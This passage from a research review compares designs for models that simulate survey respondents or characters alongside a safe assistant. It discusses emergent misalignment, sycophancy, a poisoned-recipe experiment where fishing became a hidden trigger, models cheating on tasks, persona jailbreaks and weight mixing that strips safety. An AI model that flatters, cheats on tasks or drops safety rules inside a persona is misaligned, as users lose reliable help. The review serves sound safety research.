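For OLMo-3, one of the models, the slope from medical advice to sports advice was 0.82. Suppose the model gives unsafe medical advice half of the time and unsafe sports advice 10% of the time. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the position for medical advice rises from 0 to 1. The position for sports advice then rises by 0.82, from −1.28 to −0.46, which corresponds to an unsafe rate of 32%. The developer could make this estimate without asking the model any questions about sports.

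Fitting the line requires data from earlier models, and the line predicts some behaviours better than others. When the researchers left a model out of the fit and predicted its rates, the line typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Some models also departed from the common line. OLMo-3's slope from sports to medical advice was 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

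Changing the learning rate, the length of training or other common settings reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it. Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about stopping training early. In five of the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment, they could stop before the misalignment became detectable and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. Their test might have missed small amounts of misalignment, and a coding skill may spread differently from a habit of giving bad advice.

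### Training only the last layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and developers can choose to train only some of them. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only some layers changes the slope. The table continues the OLMo-3 example, assuming that all three versions start with the same rates of 50% and 10%.

| Layers trained | Slope | Unsafe sports advice when unsafe medical advice reaches 84% |
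|---|---|---|
| First three | 1.15 | 45% |
| All | 0.82 | 32% |
| Last three | 0.69 | 28% |

The improvement was often larger in other cases. For a Qwen2.5 model, training only the last three layers typically lowered the slope by 0.28 compared with training the whole model. With results from all five models combined, training the last layers gave a lower slope than training the first layers in all ten pairs of subjects. The benefit appears only once a model has learned the behaviour well, because a flatter line can start out higher.

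Training only the last few layers could be useful for role-play fine-tuning, since a model might learn a character with less change to the assistant. But Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to give unsafe advice, which is much simpler than playing Gaston over a long conversation. The last few layers may not be enough to learn a character's knowledge and motives. Some unsafe behaviour still spread, so a developer would still have to test the assistant.

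The method didn't work for sycophancy. Models trained to flatter users on legal questions flattered them about as often on questions about finance, security or sports, regardless of which layers the researchers trained. A company that trains a companion character to agree with its user could therefore make its assistant equally agreeable, even if it changes only the last three layers.

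## One model with two modes, or separate models

A developer who wants both a safe assistant and a faithful simulator can train one model to switch between the two jobs, or keep a separate set of weights (another word for a model's parameters) for each. UserLM is a separate model, whereas SaRFT, final-layer fine-tuning and activation capping all try to make a single model safe enough for both jobs. The argument for a single model runs as follows:

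1. A model can learn to behave differently in different contexts.
2. A good assistant needs to predict people anyway.
3. A clear signal that the user wants a simulation should therefore be enough to switch the model from one job to the other.

### Learning two behaviours

Models can tie a behaviour to a context. In an experiment from *Inoculation Prompting*, a small Qwen model learned to answer in capital letters when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob.

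Models also do this when nobody wants them to. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Only the harmful recipes contained fish, so the model linked harm to anything connected with fishing.

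### Predicting people and speaking as them

An assistant has to guess how the reader will react when it drafts a complaint, and anticipate a student's mistakes when it teaches algebra. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) add in *Spectrum Tuning* that an assistant acting on someone's behalf should know how sure it is of what that person wants, so that it can ask when in doubt.

But these tasks only require knowledge about people. GPT-4o could describe a distribution almost perfectly while sampling from it badly, and an assistant rarely needs to sample. A developer training an assistant therefore has little reason to preserve the model's ability to answer as a particular person.

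Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning often makes a model worse at adapting to an unfamiliar person. They gave models a task description and some examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and had them predict the next answer. In 76 comparisons between a base model and its assistant, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what assistants learn in training. The assistants could still learn a task from examples, since instruction tuning lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons on ordinary tests of ability.

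### Is a clear signal enough?

Today's assistants already receive fairly clear signals. Shapira and colleagues told them to predict what a human would do, but base models still predicted better. This shows that an instruction isn't enough if the model hasn't been trained to respond to it properly. A signal that developers build into training might work much better.

Even then, the model would have to learn the intended boundary, and the fish recipes show how easily it can learn a different one. People could also misuse the signal. Many jailbreaks begin by asking the model to play a character, in the same words a novelist might use. A company could replace the words with a setting that only approved accounts can switch on. That would stop people from forging the signal, but it would also exclude most people who use role-play, unless the company approved nearly everyone.

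The first two claims are largely true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. One model could in principle have two modes, and whether this works depends on how well training separates them.

### The case for separate weights

The formula for preference training treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that makes "yes" more likely after a persona prompt can also change the answer to a question asked without a persona.

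Training a model to imitate even harmless human variety can have side effects. *Inoculation Prompting* describes a model that became broadly misaligned after it was fine-tuned to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes didn't have this effect. Any faithful survey sample includes some people with unusual tastes, so training a model to simulate one could cause the same problem. A persona prompt might prevent it, but using separate weights for the simulator would rule out any effect on the assistant.

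Separate models also let a company set different rules for each. A model that convincingly imitates conspiracy believers could help a health ministry plan a campaign or help someone run fake accounts. A company could restrict such a model to vetted researchers, or have it return percentages instead of text, and still offer its assistant to everyone. The company loses this control once the weights are public. *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has already released a family of specialized survey models that anyone can download, trained on more than 44,000 interview dialogues and 400,000 survey records.

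*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) makes the strongest case for separate models. Kang argues that simulation and assistance are different modelling problems, and that much of the reported failure of simulated users comes from asking an assistant to play a role. The bargaining games support this view. The UserLM results are less clear, since its base model beat the assistant only after further training. A base model is probably a better starting point for a simulator, but it still needs further training.

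Kang also proposes tandem models, in which two sets of weights cooperate. The base model writes several candidate replies to the conversation c, and an assistant picks the one with the highest score:

û = argmax s(u, c), over the candidates u⁽¹⁾ to u⁽ᴺ⁾

The assistant can screen out nonsense without writing anything itself, but its choices may bring back the problem the design is meant to avoid. Suppose 30% of the base model's replies are rude and the assistant picks a polite one whenever it can. With five candidates, it picks a rude reply only when all five are rude, about 0.2% of the time. To avoid this, the assistant would need to judge whether a reply is coherent and ignore whether it is pleasant.

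### Centaur, a specialist

Centaur is the best-tested separate simulator. Its developers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains sessions from about 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. The developers computed the training loss only on the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict people's choices and not the wording of the instructions.

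Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks from Psych-201 that were not in its training data. Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10, so the true value is probably between about 0.08 and 0.48. Instruction tuning made predictions worse by an average of 0.11, so a different kind of post-training can apparently improve prediction by more than the usual kind harms it.

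Centaur looks less impressive on SimBench. It scored 8.54, which is better than the base model's 1.21 but worse than the 16.56 scored by the general assistant made from the same base.

These results are consistent, because Centaur outscores the base model on both benchmarks. It is compared with the assistant only on SimBench, where the assistant has several advantages. Most of SimBench's questions come from outside the laboratory, and many concern public opinion, which Centaur's training hardly covered. Centaur also learned to continue a record of one person's choices, but SimBench provides no such record and tests predictions of how a whole group's answers divide. The scoring method may matter too. Assistants stated percentages, which greatly improved their scores, whereas Centaur was trained to make choices, so it is natural to score its probabilities instead.

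Hu and colleagues also attribute the assistant's gain to doing well on questions where people mostly agree, and Centaur's to keeping more of the base model's ability to represent disagreement. A pollster with a divisive question might therefore do better with Centaur, despite its lower overall score. Centaur would probably also beat the assistant on Psych-201, because assistants generally did worse than their base models there. Neither benchmark tests whether Centaur refuses dangerous requests.

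### Adapters trained on a pilot survey

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model frozen. In the most common type, LoRA, each adapted weight matrix W becomes

W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, and B and A have a narrow side of 16, the adapter contains about 131,000 numbers and W contains 16.8 million. The developer can switch the adapter on for simulation and off for everything else. The two jobs then share almost all of their weights, but training for one can't change the other.

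*Beyond the Mean* tested adapters on a survey about COVID-19 misinformation, a subject on which assistants are trained to give only correct answers. Starting from a small pilot sample of real answers, it compared adapters with prompting and with statistical correction of the model's output. Adapters did best on nearly every measure, including the overall spread of answers, the links between people's characteristics and their answers, and accuracy for individuals. But quality varied between subsamples, so a good average could hide a badly simulated group.

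The adapters came with a small classifier that selects an answer option instead of writing text. This makes them hard to misuse but also unable to hold a conversation. They also need real respondents, though perhaps fewer than an ordinary survey does. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trained models on how answers change from one group to another, and reduced the real data required by up to 69% in tests on five surveys, equivalent to needing 310 interviews instead of 1,000.

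### Mixing base and assistant weights

If a developer has both the base model and the assistant, the cheapest approach is to average them. In the simplest version, the new weights are

θ = (1 − λ) · θ_base + λ · θ_assistant

where λ is the assistant's share. This requires no training and can run without specialised chips. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, reported that the best mixture scored 20.4 on SimBench, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the assistant. They selected the best of several mixtures, so the lead of 2.2 points over the assistant may be partly luck.

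The table shows results for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. Calibration error, measured here on a knowledge test, is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The safety score comes from a test of toxic text, and higher is safer.

| Assistant's share | Instructions followed | Calibration error | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 19.4% | 0.02 | 43.2 |
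| 50% | 47.5% | 0.27 | 43.3 |
| 90% | 76.2% | 0.43 | 58.2 |
| 100% (assistant) | 77.1% | 0.53 | 86.4 |

Moving a tenth of the way back to the base model removed about two-thirds of the safety that post-training had added. For a Qwen2.5 model, the same step removed all of it. The benefits of moving back, including better calibration, grew much more slowly, so no mixture of the two models gained most of the calibration while losing little of the safety.

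The researchers argue that mixing creates no new danger, because anyone can already download the base model and no mixture is less safe than that. On the toxicity test, however, most of the Qwen mixtures scored slightly worse than the base model. Mixtures also follow instructions far better than base models, which makes them more useful to someone who wants toxic text. And mixing produces one compromise model, not a model with two modes, so a person asking for medical advice would get the same weakened model as a researcher running a survey.

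### Life stories for base models

Base models don't reliably follow an instruction to be a certain person, but they are good at continuing a text. Kang uses this to give them a persona:

1. A base model answers an open question such as "Tell me about yourself" many times, which produces a large collection of invented life stories.
2. The model then answers demographic questions as the author of each story. This gives a probability for each trait, because a story may mention a hometown but only hint at an income.
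3. Each real survey respondent is paired with a story whose author probably has the same traits. The strength of a match is the product of the probabilities.
4. The story goes into the prompt, followed by the survey questions.

Suppose a respondent is a Republican woman in her forties. The author of one story has a 90% chance of being in their forties, a 95% chance of being a woman and a 50% chance of being a Republican. Multiplying these gives a match of 0.43. For another author the chances are 60%, 90% and 90%, which gives a match of 0.49. The second story fits better, even though its author is less likely to be in their forties.

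Base models came closer to the answers in Pew's American Trends Panel with these stories than with other kinds of persona, including for under-represented groups. With longer stories, written as interviews and checked for consistency by an assistant, the models also reproduced the exaggerated ideas American partisans have about each other. A story includes details that a list of traits leaves out, such as how someone talks and what they worry about. But the model invents these details, so any group the training text portrays badly may get unrealistic stories.

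Only people who have a base model can use the method, and the leading companies don't release theirs. Sorensen and colleagues point out that it is an open question whether a company could offer a model that adapts this freely and still enforce its safety rules.

### Training that preserves the spread of answers

Another approach is to change post-training itself. The penalty in ordinary preference training does two things at once, since it keeps the model close to the reference model and also keeps its answers varied. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each job its own setting. Their method, soft preference learning, has the optimum

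p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

where α controls variety and β controls closeness to the reference model. Ordinary preference training is the special case in which α equals β. Slocum and colleagues show how extreme that case can be. If 80% of labellers prefer one of two answers that were equally likely before training, then with β at 0.1, a common value, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. With α raised to 1 and β set low, it would give it about 80% of the time.

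The worked example at the start, with a reward gap of 1 and β of 0.5, shows what this can and can't repair. Raising α to 1 has the following effect:

| Split in the reference model | Answer that training rewards | Ordinary training | Soft preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | the 55% answer | 90/10 | 75/25 |
| 55/45 | the 45% answer | 14/86 | 29/71 |

Soft preference learning makes narrowing much milder but doesn't fix normative shift. On the antibiotics question, in the bottom row, far too many of the simulated public still give the correct answer. The method preserves the spread of labellers' preferences, but labellers judge which answer is better, not which one people would give. If nearly all of them prefer the correct answer, the model will nearly always give it.

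In tests on small Mistral models, the method produced more varied stories and better-calibrated answers, though quality fell when α was too high. The main tests didn't compare the models with real survey respondents or measure refusals.

Spectrum Tuning deals with normative shift more directly, because the model learns from what people said. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including opinions, ratings and random draws, and trained base models to predict each answer from a description and earlier examples. The trained models matched the distributions in new datasets better than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one. The ordinary assistants did worse than the base models on every dataset.

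Assistant training evidently hadn't destroyed the ability to match a distribution. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distributions was 0.228 for assistants and 0.083 for base models. After Spectrum Tuning it was 0.069, whether training had started from the base model or from the assistant. With UserLM, however, a simulator made from an assistant remained much worse than one made from a base model, perhaps because choosing among a few options is easier to relearn than writing like a real user.

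However, the tuned models were no longer strong assistants. Those made from base models scored about the same as the base models on general tests, and worse than ordinary assistants. Sorensen and colleagues think that chatting well and producing faithful distributions may conflict so deeply that developers will need specialised models.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting tries to control how a model generalises from bad training examples. The developer adds an instruction that requests the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to every example, and removes it after training. This probably works because the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less. The method greatly reduced broad misalignment in the experiments with insecure code and with unpopular tastes. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché,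 Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a reduction of 75 to 90% in Anthropic's production training, where the bad behaviour was cheating on tasks.

A persona prompt in every training example could do the same job for a survey simulator.

The boundary is again the weakness. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could become misaligned when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if it had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

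Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trace this to a lack of contrast. If every example has the same instruction, nothing in the data shows how the model should behave without it. They added clean examples under a variety of other prompts, including ones that told the model not to show the bad behaviour. They repeated these examples, which were only 5% of the original data, until they made up a quarter of the training. Across five tests, unwanted behaviour under unrelated or similar prompts fell to about the level of models trained only on clean data. The behaviour came back when bad examples were mislabelled as clean, but the reverse mistake did little harm.

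For a survey simulator, the clean examples could be correct answers to questionnaires that describe no respondent. The persona prompts should also vary in wording. Riché and Warncke (2026) warn in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that a skill learned under one fixed prompt may appear only under that prompt. Rewording the prompt during training reduces this risk. Nobody seems to have tried combining clean examples with varied prompts on survey data.

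Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter that already has the bad trait. They attach it during training and discard it afterward. The simplest version left fewer unexpected triggers than a prompt did, and it worked for traits that a prompt can't bring out, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to produce it. Its advantage in overall performance is uncertain because the results varied widely across nine tests.

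### Does safety training hold while a persona is active?

A shared model has to relax some of its rules during a simulation and keep others. A simulated respondent should be able to state a false belief, but not to explain how to make a bomb. Assistants often drop both kinds of rule together under persona jailbreaks, although the models in *Disentangling Intent from Role* learned to keep their safety rules in every role.

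Whether such training reaches new personas depends on how well it generalises. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) found that some kinds generalise surprisingly well. After they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the models' own rate of misbehaviour in a test using fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on documents explaining Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases resembling the test improved test scores but not results in separate audits. These results suggest that developers should teach a model the reasons for a rule instead of training it to refuse separately for each villain it might play. They are weaker evidence about personas, because the Assistant is in its own character both when it advises someone and when it acts well itself.

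Lindsey (December 2026) is more pessimistic, writing in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of contexts. In a model with two modes, the effects of training on respondents' prejudices may therefore stay within the simulation mode, but safety training may also fail to affect that mode.

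Making the Assistant's character stronger could also damage simulation. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* trains models to be a single kind and honest person instead of teaching them mainly to refuse. These models resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better than models with ordinary refusal training, and refused fewer harmless requests. But much of the training consists of that person's answers to personality and values questionnaires, including 249 questions from the World Values Survey, which researchers also use to test silicon samples. A model that has learned one admirable set of answers might be worse at giving other people's. Developers should check for this before using the method on a shared model.

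### The designs compared

"Not measured" means that the studies described here provide no direct test.

| Design | Fidelity | Safety evidence | Cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with a persona prompt | Good at stating a group's percentages, poor at answering as its members | Some personas greatly weaken refusals | Very low | Anyone |
| Centaur | Beats its base model on both benchmarks, but trails the assistant on SimBench | Not measured | Large human dataset and fine-tuning | Anyone who can run a 70-billion-parameter model |
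| Adapter from a pilot survey | Best of three approaches on one survey | Not measured with the adapter on; assistant unchanged with it off | Some real interviews and light training | Anyone who can fine-tune a model |
| Mixed weights | Slightly above the assistant on SimBench | Large loss on a toxicity test; refusals not measured | Almost none | Anyone with both sets of weights |
| Base model with life stories | Closer to Pew's results than other personas | Not measured | Writing and matching stories, long prompts | Anyone with a base model |
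| Soft preference learning | More varied answers; match with real people not measured | Refusals not measured | Similar to ordinary preference training | Developers who do their own post-training |
| Spectrum Tuning | Equals or beats base models in 20 of 21 comparisons | Not measured | Fine-tuning on more than 90 tasks | Anyone who can fine-tune an open model |
| Persona prompts used as inoculation | Not measured | Works against broad misalignment in other settings, but similar prompts can bring it back | A few extra words per example, plus clean examples | Anyone who can fine-tune a model |
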